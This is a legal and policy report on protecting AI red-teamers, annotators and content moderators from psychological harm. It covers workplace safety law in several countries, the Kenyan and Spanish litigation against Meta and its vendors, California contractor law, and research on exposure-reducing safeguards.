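In late 2025 Australia's Department of Defence became the first federal employer convicted of failing to manage psychosocial risks, according to *Defence convicted after RAAF worker’s death* by Comcare, the federal safety regulator. A worker had shown growing distress during a performance-management process, and the worker's supervisors lacked the necessary training. The court fined the department A$188,000, out of a maximum of A$500,000, and ordered it to publicise the offence. According to Simpson Grierson's *188k reminder psychological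 risks are health and safety risks*, the department had policies on psychological risk but had not followed them.

Fines of this size would not trouble a large AI developer, even though Australian companies cannot insure against safety fines. Bad publicity or an order to stop a test a week before a product launch might worry it more. No company is publicly known to have been prosecuted for exposing red-teamers or data annotators to disturbing material.

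Enforcement also depends on staff. New South Wales added 51 inspectors in March 2026, 20 of whom deal only with psychosocial risk. They can visit without notice and issue fines on the spot. More than four million people work in the state, so each of the 20 covers over 200,000 workers. Victoria planned no major change to enforcement, and its inspectors take into account that some businesses need time to adjust. South Australia's code took effect only on 19 February 2026, according to SafeWork SA's *Managing Psychosocial Hazards at Work* (2026).

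### A two-week test of an image model

A hypothetical Melbourne developer wants to know whether users can make its new image model produce gore, sexual violence and fake nudes of real people. It recruits twelve red-teamers, five of them employees and seven freelancers. Under the original plan, each works at home for ten eight-hour days, writing prompts and judging 600 full-size images a day, for a group total of 72,000. The company will give everyone the number of a counselling line.

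**Identifying the hazards.** The traumatic images are the obvious hazard. High job demands are another, because the quota allows 48 seconds per image. The testers work alone, and freelancers who hope for more work may be afraid to complain. Some must also imagine how an abuser would phrase a request.

The Australian Government's code accepts that costly controls may be unreasonable when a hazard is brief, infrequent and mild. This exposure lasts only two weeks, but it is frequent and more than mild, so the code's exception does not support the suggestion by the company's lawyer that two weeks is too short to justify expensive precautions.

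The company consults all twelve testers by sending them the draft plan and some non-graphic descriptions of the expected images, then holding a paid meeting. It includes the freelancers because it controls their tasks. If the employees have a health and safety representative, the company must involve that person too. It also offers an anonymous form, since few people will tell a room of strangers about a past assault.

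The testers object to the quota more than to the pictures. Two would rather use prompts from a prepared list than write their own. One has a small daughter and does not want to see pictures of injured children. The company has to take these views into account before it decides, and then tell the testers what it decided.

**Choosing the controls.** The company now works down the hierarchy, moving to each level only for the risk that remains.

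| Level | What the company does | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Drops all prompts for sexual images of children, and any attack that an earlier test has already covered | Gore, sexual violence and fake nudes |
| Substitution | Tests first whether the model's filter accepts a request, before it draws anything | Some faults appear only in the finished image |
| Isolation | Lets software judge the clear cases, and sends engineers written descriptions of faults instead of pictures | Testers still see the doubtful images |
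| Engineering | Shows small black-and-white thumbnails, which testers enlarge only when they have to | Some judgements need the full image in colour |
| Administrative | Limits viewing to two hours each morning, rotates categories, and gives an accurate warning before anyone signs up | People may skip breaks or hide their distress |

Australian law makes it a crime to produce sexual images of children, even with an AI model, so the company would have had to drop those prompts anyway. It can't eliminate the other categories without abandoning the test. WorkSafe Victoria accepts that elimination may not be reasonably practicable if it would prevent a company from making its product, or if exposure is inherent in the job.

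Most of the other measures come from official examples. WorkSafe Victoria's *Appendix C* recommends automated filters, thumbnails, black-and-white images and rotation. It also suggests scheduling disturbing tasks early in a shift, so people have time to wind down or find company before they go home.

If the software handles five out of every six images, 12,000 remain. Each tester then sees 100 a day instead of 600, and has 72 seconds for each instead of 48. The company chooses the time limit, since the law sets no maximum. The plan also includes a counsellor and a daily conversation with a manager.

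Because the test lasts only two weeks, the company reviews its controls each evening by checking how many images each person has seen and how they are. On the fourth day, the engineers want to switch to a version of the model that draws more realistic wounds. Employers in Victoria must review their controls before any change that is likely to alter the risk, so the company does this before giving the testers the new version.

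On the sixth day, a tester reports nightmares. The company arranges help and takes her off the images at full pay. Her report also obliges the company to review the controls for the other eleven testers. It finds that the filter has been letting through far more gore than expected, and tightens it. The company contacts everyone again a month after the test, because some people may fall ill only after it ends.

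### Why a counselling line is not enough

The original plan would have breached the Victorian rules from the first morning, even if the counsellors were excellent and nobody fell ill. The company had to reduce the risk as far as was reasonably practicable, and it had not used thumbnails, filters or a lower quota, though all were available and fairly cheap. Giving workers a counsellor's phone number does not change which images they see, how many they see or how long they have for each.

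Under Regulation 15, training cannot be the main control while changes to the work are practicable. The company therefore could not defend itself by arguing that it had also trained the testers in resilience and told them how to recognise trauma. Under the federal code, measures that only reduce the impact of harm after it occurs are "inferior" to redesigning the work.

The plan should still include counselling, which regulators recommend and the tester with nightmares needs. Counselling may be the largest part of the plan where exposure is unavoidable and the company has done everything else it reasonably can, but that will seldom be true of images on a screen that the company controls.

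### The European Union and Ireland

EU Directive 89/391, adopted in 1989, obliges employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". It does not mention traumatic material, but its general principles resemble the hierarchy of controls. Employers must avoid risks, evaluate those they cannot avoid, combat them at source, and put collective protection before individual protection. They must also adapt work to the individual, partly to reduce the effects of monotonous work and a predetermined pace, which makes this principle relevant to labelling quotas.

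A directive takes effect through national law, so protection depends on what each member state has enacted and how well it enforces those rules. The directive defines a worker as someone employed by an employer, which excludes genuine freelancers. A separate law, the Platform Work Directive, covers some people who work through online platforms, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

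Ireland has the most relevant guidance. In September 2023, its safety regulator and State Claims Agency published advice for employers whose staff have to view sensitive material (The Irish Times, *Employers urged to manage risks for workers required to view sensitive images*, 2023). The guidance, the Health and Safety Authority's *Psychosocial Risk Assessment*, covers text as well as images. It treats reviewing graphic material as a task with a serious and known risk, for which Irish law requires a separate risk assessment.

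Aoife, the annotator in Dublin, could use this against her vendor. The vendor described the job as customer-service work, which suggests that it either had not assessed the real task or had concealed the result. Under the guidance, companies that outsource such work should also make sure their contractors meet the same standards. A developer that never asked the vendor for its risk assessment would be ignoring this advice.

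The Irish guidance puts counselling and phone lines in the last of three groups of measures, after preventing exposure and designing the work well. Its diagram of the hierarchy shows employee support at the "least effective" end, in place of protective equipment.

But the guidance relies too heavily on choosing tough people. It suggests that employers replace the hazard "or consider hiring those that are better suited to the role", and recommends psychological testing and questions about past trauma. Hiring different people leaves the hazard in place. In one of its case studies, Hannah takes a job reviewing sensitive files, finds it very different from what she expected, and falls ill. The guidance does call for clearer job descriptions, but its first lesson is that employers should vet recruits for "mental robustness". An honest description would have let Hannah decide for herself whether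 to take the job, without revealing her medical history.

### The United Kingdom

Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, British employers must protect their employees' health, safety and welfare as far as is reasonably practicable. They owe a similar duty to non-employees whom their business puts at risk, so a freelance red-teamer has some protection. Regulations from 1999 require employers to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to both groups.

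The Health and Safety Executive, the main British regulator, applies these duties to work-related stress. Its Management Standards cover six sources of stress: demands, control, support, relationships, role and change. An employer can fit traumatic material under "demands", but the standards do not list it separately. A vendor could assess all six with a general staff survey without asking how many violent images people see.

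The regulator can issue improvement notices and prosecute. In 2003, it served a notice over stress on a hospital trust in Dorset. It does not take up individual cases of stress, and generally looks for signs of a wider failure in an organisation before it investigates. If testers on separate contracts fall ill one at a time, the regulator may never recognise a wider failure, so they would do better to complain together.

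### The United States

The United States has no federal standard on psychosocial hazards, so the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) would have to rely on the general duty clause of the 1970 safety act. It requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are causing or likely to cause "death or serious physical harm".

OSHA's General Duty Clause is hard to apply to psychological hazards mainly because it covers only hazards that are causing or likely to cause "death or serious physical harm." OSHA has used the clause against employers who failed to protect staff from violent patients or customers, but the expected injuries in those cases were physical. A regulator could argue that traumatic material leads to suicide, or that PTSD has physical effects, but it would have to prove that such harm was likely and identify a feasible precaution. The clause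 protects only employees, so it excludes most platform workers.

OSHA may not learn of the illness, because employers have to record a mental illness as work-related only if the employee volunteers an opinion from a qualified health professional saying that it is. A labelling firm could lose a dozen people to depression and have none of those cases in its injury log.

In July 2025 OSHA proposed to narrow the clause further by excluding hazards that are inseparable from certain professional activities, such as stunts and live entertainment. The proposal was not about data work, but a developer could use the same reasoning to argue that disturbing output is inseparable from red-teaming. One possible reply is that the testers in the Melbourne example could easily avoid five-sixths of the images, though not all of them.

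### What ISO 45003 adds

ISO 45003, published in 2021, is an international standard for managing psychological health and safety at work. It accompanies ISO 45001, a general safety standard that companies can hire auditors to certify they meet. ISO 45003 offers guidelines rather than requirements, so inspectors cannot punish a company merely for ignoring it.

The standard is most useful where the law doesn't address psychological hazards. A developer can require its vendors in Nairobi, Manila and Dublin to follow the same method of finding hazards, changing the work and checking the results. If the contract makes the standard binding, the developer can enforce it, although the worker usually can't. Courts and regulators can also use the standard to judge what a careful company would do. Ireland's regulator drew on it for the guidance on sensitive content.

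A company can follow any management standard and still make poor decisions. ISO 45003, for example, sets no limits on hours, images or quotas. A developer that wants to do more than follow procedure should also put those limits in the contract.

### Is psychological risk too subjective to regulate?

Distress has no unit of measurement comparable to the decibel for noise, and an image that one tester forgets within hours may keep another awake for weeks. Employers can reasonably complain that they do not know how much exposure is too much. Ireland's guidance acknowledges that the effects are not all foreseeable and differ between employees.

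The law deals with part of this by regulating the work rather than the worker's feelings. An inspector can count the images, hours and breaks, and can check whether a filter exists and is switched on. In Victoria, a psychosocial hazard must also be capable of causing a response that creates a risk to health or safety, so a tester's bad afternoon does not by itself establish a breach.

Nobody knows, though, whether two hours a day of violent images is much safer than four, so two inspectors could reach different conclusions about the same plan. This uncertainty is a good argument against setting a precise legal limit now, but a weak one against requiring obvious precautions, such as not showing workers images they have no reason to see. A company can do that without knowing how many images are safe.

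Vague duties can also encourage paperwork. A company unsure what the law requires may write a policy, hold a workshop and file the certificates. Both Defence and Kozarov's employer had policies that they did not follow. An inspector learns more from last week's task log than from the policy.

### Can inspectors reach people who work at home?

Under Australia's model workplace safety law, inspectors generally need consent or a warrant to enter the parts of a home used only for living. An inspector who did enter would learn very little about psychological hazards from seeing the laptop someone works on.

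The company's servers deliver the hazard to workers and also hold the evidence of exposure. A platform's records can show what each person saw, for how long, at what pace and after which warning. An inspector can require the company to hand over these records without visiting anyone's home. In this respect, AI work should be easier to inspect than a building site, where the dust has cleared before an inspector arrives.

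Keeping those records can harm workers. The Australian Government's code lists excessive monitoring of tasks and breaks as a hazard in itself. A company can record how much violent material it has sent to a tester without recording when she leaves her desk.

Distance is a harder problem for regulators than access to workers' homes. If a San Francisco platform sends tasks to a freelancer in Brisbane and has no Australian office, the Australian regulator may have nobody nearby to question and no local assets from which to collect a fine. It may not know that the freelancer exists until she complains, and she may not know that she can. Inspectors could start with developers and vendors that have local offices and ask them for a list of everyone who handles harmful material on their behalf.

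Employers can also move the most disturbing work out of the home. Ireland's regulator recommends a separate space, such as an office, for people who do this work, so that they can keep it apart from the rest of their lives. The Melbourne developer could offer its twelve testers a quiet room for the two hours of viewing each morning, with a manager next door, and let them do their other work at home.

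## Can workers reach the developer behind an outsourcing firm or platform?

Workers in Kenya and California have persuaded courts to keep a vendor's client in the case, but they have not yet won a lasting judgment against one. In June 2023 a Kenyan judge found that Meta was the principal employer of the Facebook moderators whom Sama had hired. An appeal court set that finding aside 15 months later, and no judgment from a full trial has replaced it.

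### Three arguments

Most of the cases concern content moderation, where the social media platform is in the same position as an AI developer because it owns the work and a vendor supplies the workers. A worker can make three arguments.

| Argument | What she has to show | What she gains |
|---|---|---|
| She is an employee | The company that hired her as a contractor directs her work | Minimum wage, injury insurance and an employee's safety rights |
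| The developer is her employer | The developer decides what she does, how fast and for how much, alone or together with the vendor | An employer's duties, owed by a richer company |
| The developer controlled the danger | The developer kept control of the material, the software or the pace, and was careless with it | Damages for her injury |

An Outlier contractor could argue that they are an employee, but only of Scale AI, which runs the platform, and not of the developers that buy its data. That argument would not help Aoife, the hypothetical Dublin annotator, because her vendor already employs her. She would have to argue that the developer was also her employer, or that it controlled what made her ill.

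Moderators in California kept TikTok in court by arguing that it controlled the danger, because only TikTok could change its review software. This argument fits AI work well when the developer supplies both the texts and the tool for labelling them, but less well when the developer sends a spreadsheet and leaves the hours, quotas and breaks to the vendor.

In the United States, a worker takes a risk by arguing that the developer employed her. If she succeeds, the developer may claim the protection from negligence suits that the workers' compensation system gives employers. In Kenya, the moderators have had good reason to argue both that the developer employed them and that it was negligent.

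### The Kenyan petitions

Daniel Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta on behalf of himself and other moderators in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court, over pay, mental health support and alleged union-busting. Nothias, a researcher at New York University, writes that a month later the companies' lawyers asked the court to stop Motaung from speaking to the press.

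Meta asked the court to drop it from the case, arguing that it was a foreign company that did no business in Kenya. In February 2023 the judge refused, but he told Motaung to get permission to serve the court papers abroad. Motaung received that permission in January 2024.

By then a second case had progressed further than Motaung's. In January 2023 Sama told its 260 Facebook moderators that their jobs would end. In March, 43 of them sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the vendor due to take over the work, and another 133 joined in April. They alleged that the redundancies were a sham and a reprisal for Motaung's lawsuit, and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama.

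*Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (Kenya Law, 2023) summarises their evidence about control. In her affidavit, Mahlet Yilma Lemma, who had applied from Ethiopia for what Sama advertised as a call-centre job, said that Meta controlled the training materials, the review software, the number of moderators, their pay and the psychological support. She had to handle between 500 and 1,000 items a day, averaging no more than 60 seconds each. At 60 seconds each, even 500 items would take more than eight hours, so in practice the quota required her to work faster than the time limit did.

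### The "true employer" ruling

On 2 June 2023, Justice Byram Ongaya ruled on the moderators' request for temporary protection until the trial. He found that Meta owned the work, provided the digital workspace, set the rules, supervised performance through its own tools and worked out the pay. Sama recruited, trained and managed staff and provided the building. He concluded that Meta was the principal employer and Sama "merely the agent". Kenya's Employment Act counts an employer's agent as an employer, so on his reading both companies employed the moderators.

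The judge had very little evidence of what Meta and Sama had agreed. Without the outsourcing contract, he relied on how the companies behaved.

He also distinguished an employer's duties from those of the owner of a workplace, which fall under Kenya's Occupational Safety and Health Act. If a court accepted that labelling software is a workplace, a developer that provided it might owe safety duties to annotators it did not employ.

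Ongaya ordered Meta and Sama to keep the moderators in their jobs until the trial and to provide proper medical and psychiatric care in place of "wellness counselling". He also barred Meta from moving the work to Majorel in the meantime, unless the moderators kept their jobs on the same or better terms.

Foxglove, which supports the moderators, thought the Kenyan court's ruling was the first of its kind in the world. Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* names OpenAI among the companies that could be affected, but acknowledges that the main case would have to confirm the ruling.

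In August 2023 the parties agreed to mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice of Kenya. They failed to settle within the 21 days allowed. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lead lawyer, accused the companies of asking for extensions to buy time. In December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt over the earlier orders. The German broadcaster DW reported that Foxglove's director told Reuters the June ruling was still the most important one.

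### Two appeal judgments on one day

On 20 September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal gave one judgment for the companies and another for the moderators.

In *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (Kenya Law, 2024), three judges set aside Ongaya's ruling "in its entirety", including the orders for psychiatric care and continued employment. Before granting temporary protection, a judge should ask whether the claimants have an arguable case, whether money could make up for their loss if they later won, and, if in doubt, which side would suffer more from the order. Ongaya had instead decided disputed facts as if the trial were over. The appeal judges left open who employed the moderators, saying that nobody could know until both sides had given evidence.

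They took the same view of the moderators' health. Sama's lawyer had argued that the moderators produced only one medical report, about insomnia. The claimants now also have the diagnoses by the head of mental health at Kenyatta National Hospital, though the companies can challenge them at trial.

In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (Kenya Law, 2024), the same judges rejected Meta's attempt to leave both cases. A court must hear evidence on whether Meta does business in Kenya and whether it employed the moderators, because both are questions of fact. Meta therefore has to defend itself at trial, but the moderators have to prove again what Ongaya had already accepted.

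Some accounts mention only one of the two judgments. Nothias's chronology calls the day a significant blow to Meta but omits the loss of the "true employer" finding. The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts* reports both judgments.

### The order of April 2026 and later claims

In April 2026 the employment court summoned Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, for cross-examination on her written evidence. It also summoned people who had given written evidence for Sama and for Kenya's safety authorities, and refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition. The two petitions now proceed together, and the second includes 187 former moderators.

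The setback for Meta reported in Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* was only procedural. The court made no finding about trafficking, unfair dismissal or mental harm, and had yet to fix a hearing date.

The cross-examination could still be decisive. The moderators say O'Hanlon's statement is misleading where it denies that Meta took part in hiring and dismissing them and that the review system had surveillance features. If her answers show that Meta watched individual workers and influenced who kept a job, they would support the claims that Meta was an employer and that it controlled the danger.

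In August 2026 another 30 former moderators claimed 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings from Meta and Sama, or 120 million each, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. Majorel's lawyer had put the 2023 petitioners' claim at one million shillings each. These are only the amounts claimed, and no Kenyan court has yet put a value on this kind of injury.

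### How the companies defend themselves

Meta's main defence is that it never employed the moderators. Meta did not sign their contracts, which named Sama, and it says it had no influence over the redundancies. It also argued that it could not obey some of the 2023 orders because only the immigration department can issue work permits.

Sama agrees that it was the employer and describes Meta as a customer. It says the jobs no longer existed because it left content moderation altogether in March 2023. Majorel's lawyer argued that a court needs to look for a hidden employer only when nobody admits to being the employer, and that Sama does admit it.

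That is a good argument against replacing Sama with Meta, but a weaker one against holding both responsible, because a vendor can sign the contracts while its client sets the pace of work. Mutemi cited a 2005 Kenyan appeal decision for the principle that a company that assigns and supervises outsourced work cannot escape liability when a worker is harmed. The Court of Appeal did not rule on the point in 2024, so the trial judge will have to decide it.

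Meta has used the same defence in Spain. In 2025 a Telus subsidiary dismissed 2,062 people who had moderated Facebook and Instagram in Barcelona. FIST, a small union, asked the Catalan High Court to annul the dismissals, arguing that Meta shared responsibility for them. Meta's lawyer told the court in September 2026 that the relationship was "purely commercial", according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

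The court has since asked for the kind of document that Ongaya lacked. Solé Altimira (2026), in *La Justicia exige a Meta el contrato con la empresa*, reports that the judges have put off their ruling until they obtain Meta's agreements with the subcontractor. Barna News' *Court seeks Meta contract after Barcelona job cuts* (2026) adds that they want a complete, translated copy. The case is about dismissal, but the contract could also help injured workers because it may show who set the quotas, who could change the software and who agreed to pay for psychological care. An annotator's lawyer should ask for the equivalent document at the start of a case.

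### California's ABC test

In California the law presumes that a worker is an employee. To treat her as a contractor, the company must prove three things, known as the ABC test: 

- **A:** she is free from its control and direction, under the contract and in fact.
- **B:** her work is outside the usual course of its business.
- **C:** she customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

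Rosa, a hypothetical pharmacy assistant in Fresno, spends her evenings writing violent prompts for a platform that sells training data. The platform is her only client. She chooses her hours and can decline a project, but the platform sets her rate, takes screenshots of her computer, stops paying when a timer runs out and can move her to lower-paid work without notice.

Part A is arguable. Rosa chooses her own hours, which helps the platform, but the timer and screenshots suggest that it directs her once she starts. Part B is much harder for the platform because it sells training data, which is what Rosa produces. The platform might reply that it is a technology company that only connects workers with clients. Ride-hailing companies made the same argument about drivers, with little success in California's courts, before voters gave them an exemption in 2020.

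Part C also favours Rosa because she has no labelling business of her own. The platform must prove all three parts to win.

Different facts could change the result. A hospital that hired Rosa once to label some messages could argue that labelling was outside its usual business. A consultant who red-teams models for several developers would probably meet part C, and might qualify for one of the statute's exemptions for professionals or for dealings between businesses. If an exemption applied, a court would use an older test that weighs many factors.

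Even if Rosa wins, that would not make the developer that bought her prompts liable, because the ABC test applies only to the company that hired her. Another California statute makes some client companies share liability for wages and injury insurance with the contractors that supply their workers, and bars them from shifting their own safety duties to those contractors. But it applies to work at the client's premises or worksite, so Rosa, who works at home, would struggle to use it.

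### *McKinney v. Scale AI*

Steve McKinney, a former contributor to Scale AI's projects, filed the most important lawsuit testing these rules for annotators in December 2024. He alleged that Scale monitored contributors with screenshots, docked their pay when tasks ran over time, and moved them to lower-paying projects without notice. Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle them.

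The settlement covers people who worked as contributors for Scale or Smart Ecosystem, or through the staffing firm HireArt, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. King & Siegel report that the San Francisco Superior Court has preliminarily approved it. Preliminary approval means a judge finds the settlement reasonable enough to put to the workers, who can then object or opt out before the court decides whether to make it final.

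The lawsuit was about wages, overtime, breaks and expenses, so the settlement did not resolve whether disturbing prompts made anyone ill, whether Scale's warnings were adequate or how much compensation a psychological injury warrants. Those questions are at issue in *Schuster*, the separate suit over violent and sexual material. The settlement also did not establish that contributors were employees, though a company that expected to pass the ABC test easily would have had less reason to settle.

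Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* reports that the firm filed a similar class action against Surge AI in May 2025. Clarkson represents the workers and is seeking more clients, which is a reason for some caution about its view that the law is settled. Also in May 2025, the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale's pay practices, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*. Scale said feedback from contributors was overwhelmingly positive. With the federal investigation over, contributors have to rely more on private lawsuits and state officials.

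Gazetteer SF also describes a New York worker, Chloe Agape, who says she did similar work for Scale as a contractor, as an hourly employee and on a salary. If her account is right, her rights changed twice while she did much the same work.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides. It applies when a platform organises paid work at a client's request and uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. It covers work done in the EU even if the platform has no office there.

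Under the directive, national law must presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts indicate that the platform controls and directs the work. The platform then has to prove otherwise. California's test presumes employment from the start, but under the directive the worker first needs some evidence of control, and each country decides what counts.

Monitoring can be evidence in an employment case. In October 2026 noyb, a European digital rights group, filed privacy complaints about how Outlier tracks its 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026). Regulators don't have to decide whether the workers are employees to resolve these complaints. But if an investigation established what Outlier records and how it uses the records, a worker could cite those findings.

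The directive also requires platforms to assess the risks that their automated systems pose to workers, including psychosocial risks, and to take steps to prevent harm. Platforms may not use those systems to put undue pressure on workers or endanger their mental health. An annotator could invoke these rules against a timer that leaves her no chance to recover after a graphic passage. The rules do not specifically address the passage itself, but the EU's general safety law covers it once she counts as an employee.

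These safety rules protect only employees, so they don't cover genuine freelancers. The directive also does little to reach an AI developer that only buys the data. It requires equal protection for people who work for a platform through an intermediary, which prevents the platform from avoiding its obligations by using a subcontractor. But the developer is usually the platform's customer, and a traditional outsourcing firm with offices and supervisors may not count as a platform.

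Some member states already had presumptions before the directive's deadline of 2 December 2026. Spain's 2021 law covers only delivery riders, while Belgium's and Portugal's 2023 rules cover platforms more generally. If a country has missed the deadline, workers generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private platform, but they can ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with it.

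The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, has been negotiating global standards for platform work. In June 2025 its members chose to pursue a binding convention with more detailed recommendations, and scheduled the second round of talks for June 2026. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so even if this one is adopted, Kenya and the Philippines would each have to ratify it before it could protect annotators in Nairobi or Manila.

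### Does liability improve the work or move it?

If a lawsuit makes one site expensive, a company can respond by protecting the workers there or by moving the work elsewhere. Meta's contractors have made three large rounds of job cuts in Nairobi and Barcelona, each after workers there had brought claims.

| Jobs cut | What came before | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| Nairobi, early 2023: 260 moderators | Motaung's lawsuit in May 2022 | Sama wrote that it would concentrate on labelling images, but a moderator says it told staff that Meta had refused to renew |
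| Barcelona, 2025: 2,062 staff | Claims over pay, safety and mental health | Meta had ended the contract |
| Nairobi, April 2026: 1,108 staff | Four years of litigation against Meta and Sama | Meta had ended the contract |

The order of events is consistent with retaliation but doesn't prove it. Technology companies also end contracts to save money, to replace people with software or because they need less of the work. Sama gave conflicting explanations in 2023. The moderators can pursue this in cross-examination, but it does not establish that the lawsuit was the real reason.

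Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) dates Sama's redundancy notice to 16 April, six days before Capital Business reported the order summoning Meta's director. The order is therefore unlikely to have caused the cuts, unless Meta expected it. Sama's country lead said only that client programmes change, as is normal in the industry.

The Barcelona union makes the most specific accusation. It says more than 1,200 legal claims were pending before the dismissals, and that the companies moved the work to Austria, Germany and Slovakia to get rid of the workforce and its lawsuits, according to Catalan News' *Catalan High Court hears case over mass layoffs of Meta contractors* (2026). The companies say they had a genuine economic reason and that the works council agreed to the dismissals. Many of the claims concerned unequal pay for different languages,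 so even if litigation influenced the decision, liability for mental harm may have played only a small part.

If litigation was behind these moves, they look more like attempts to replace a workforce that complained than to escape a country's safety law. Austria, Germany and Slovakia are all bound by the same EU safety directive as Spain, and Meta's new vendor in 2023 was in Kenya, like its previous one. Cheaper labour does not obviously explain a move from Barcelona to Germany either.

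Majorel made the clearest statement that legal action led to job losses. It told the Court of Appeal that Ongaya's orders had stopped it from moderating content and forced it to dismiss more than 200 people in December 2023. Majorel had an interest in saying this because it wanted the orders overturned, but an order that bars a vendor from doing its main work could easily lead to dismissals. However, this order was a temporary ban on moving work, and a judgment requiring compensation or safer conditions would work differently.

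Scola's lawsuit is some evidence on the other side, because it led Facebook to promise safer working conditions for its American moderators. But liability in one country can leave conditions elsewhere unchanged. The settlement did not cover Nairobi, where moderators later told the court that their counsellors were not qualified psychologists.

Even the fear that outsourcing work will leave a country can weaken protection for its workers. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's government has in effect taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. This is an opinion about a separate case, but the incentive is real. After the country has just lost 1,108 jobs, the government may hesitate to send inspectors to the next labelling firm.

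Courts can make it more expensive to move the work elsewhere. If the Barcelona union wins, the dismissed staff could get their jobs back, and the union puts the possible cost at more than €90 million. A rule that made developers liable for dangers they control, wherever the work takes place, would be more effective because they could no longer escape liability by moving the work.

If liability depends on control, a developer's lawyer may advise it to know as little as possible about the vendor's quotas and counsellors. A developer that redesigns the labelling software to blur images could face more legal risk than one that sends the raw files and never asks how they are handled. California's approach partly avoids this problem, since inspecting a contractor's work or suggesting improvements does not by itself make the client liable. Lawmakers could reduce the problem further by requiring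 every developer that commissions harmful material to check the conditions in which people will read it, so that a developer would gain nothing by staying uninformed.

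## Which safeguards reduce the harm?

The surest safeguard a developer can look for when inspecting a vendor's working conditions is less exposure to disturbing material. Blurring the material workers still see may help a little, though experiments have had mixed results. Supportive colleagues and good counsellors are worth having, but there is little proof that they prevent illness. No known trial has followed red-teamers or data annotators long enough to show that any safeguard prevents illness.

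### Satisfied workers may be no healthier

A company can easily measure whether workers like or use a safeguard, but those measures can be misleading about whether it reduces harm. It takes longer to learn whether fewer people develop symptoms or go on sick leave, and whether those who fall ill recover.

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 80 Korean speakers a simulated job moderating comments for a fictional news site. Each person judged 100 comments, half of them hateful. One group of 20 saw the comments as written. For the others, software hid the target of the comment, replaced offensive phrases with milder ones, or did both and let people click to see the original. Of the group that saw only the milder phrases, 75% agreed that the feature had helped protect their mental well-being.

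Their mood scores do not support this. On a scale from −24 to +24, mood fell by about ten points both in that group and in the group that saw the raw comments. Fatigue rose in every group, with no significant difference between them. A study with 20 people per group can miss a modest benefit, but these figures show no sign that milder phrasing improved mood.

Even mood at the end of a session is only an indirect measure of illness. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* suggests adapting questionnaires from social work, nursing and emergency response, whose workers report similar symptoms. A vendor using such a questionnaire could introduce each new safeguard to some teams first, then compare symptoms and sick leave between teams.

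### Removing material before anyone sees it

Measures that keep harmful content off people's screens altogether are at the top of the hierarchy of controls. To remove duplicates, software gives every file a short code, called a hash, and drops any file whose hash matches that of a file already labelled. Looser matching also catches cropped or resized copies. A program called a classifier can then label the obvious cases and send people only the uncertain ones.

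No known trial has compared annotators' health with and without these tools. The case for them is mostly common sense, since an image can't distress someone who never sees it. It also fits the surveys that link daily exposure to more distress. In *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021) reviewed the options for moderators and also favoured limiting exposure where possible.

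Current models can probably take over much more of the work than automated systems did at X two years ago. Park and colleagues cite X's 2024 transparency report, in which automated systems alone handled only 0.25% of the more than two million hateful posts that X removed. People were involved in the rest. However, this figure only shows how one platform divided the work at that time.

Automated red-teaming still leaves people the material that software cannot handle. Pendse and colleagues warn that this material may become stranger and more disturbing as developers automate more of the work. Halving the number of images testers see might then reduce the strain by much less than half, so developers should track the severity of the remaining material as well as the amount.

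Letting software make the decisions while a person watches may not reduce the harm. In one experiment in *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation*, 221 people saw disturbing images. Those who only looked at the images had a larger rise in negative feelings than those who also had to make decisions about the content. An annotator who watches a classifier make decisions could therefore be worse off than one who makes them herself, if both see the same images.

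### Blurring, greyscale and muted sound

In 2019, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested greyscale and blurring on live review work at Google, where they both worked (*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*). *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) reports that greyscale improved moderators' positive feelings and that they still caught the most violent images, but that blurring irritated them. Park and colleagues describe the same experiment as favourable to both filters, so the result for blurring is less clear. The experiment's main strength is that it used real moderators doing their usual job.

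Das and colleagues tested whether workers would do better if they could control how images were blurred. They hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to each classify three sexual, three violent and three harmless images. A strong blur that workers could not remove lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points compared with clear images. Workers who could uncover a small area by moving the mouse over it were as accurate as those who saw clear images, and about as fast.

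The workers then imagined doing the job for a living. Of those who used the mouse-over design, 18% said it would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw unblurred images. The figure was 51% for those who had to click to uncover each blurred area, so a clumsy tool may add to the strain. But the task took only about 15 minutes, and the mouse-over design made no significant difference to negative mood.

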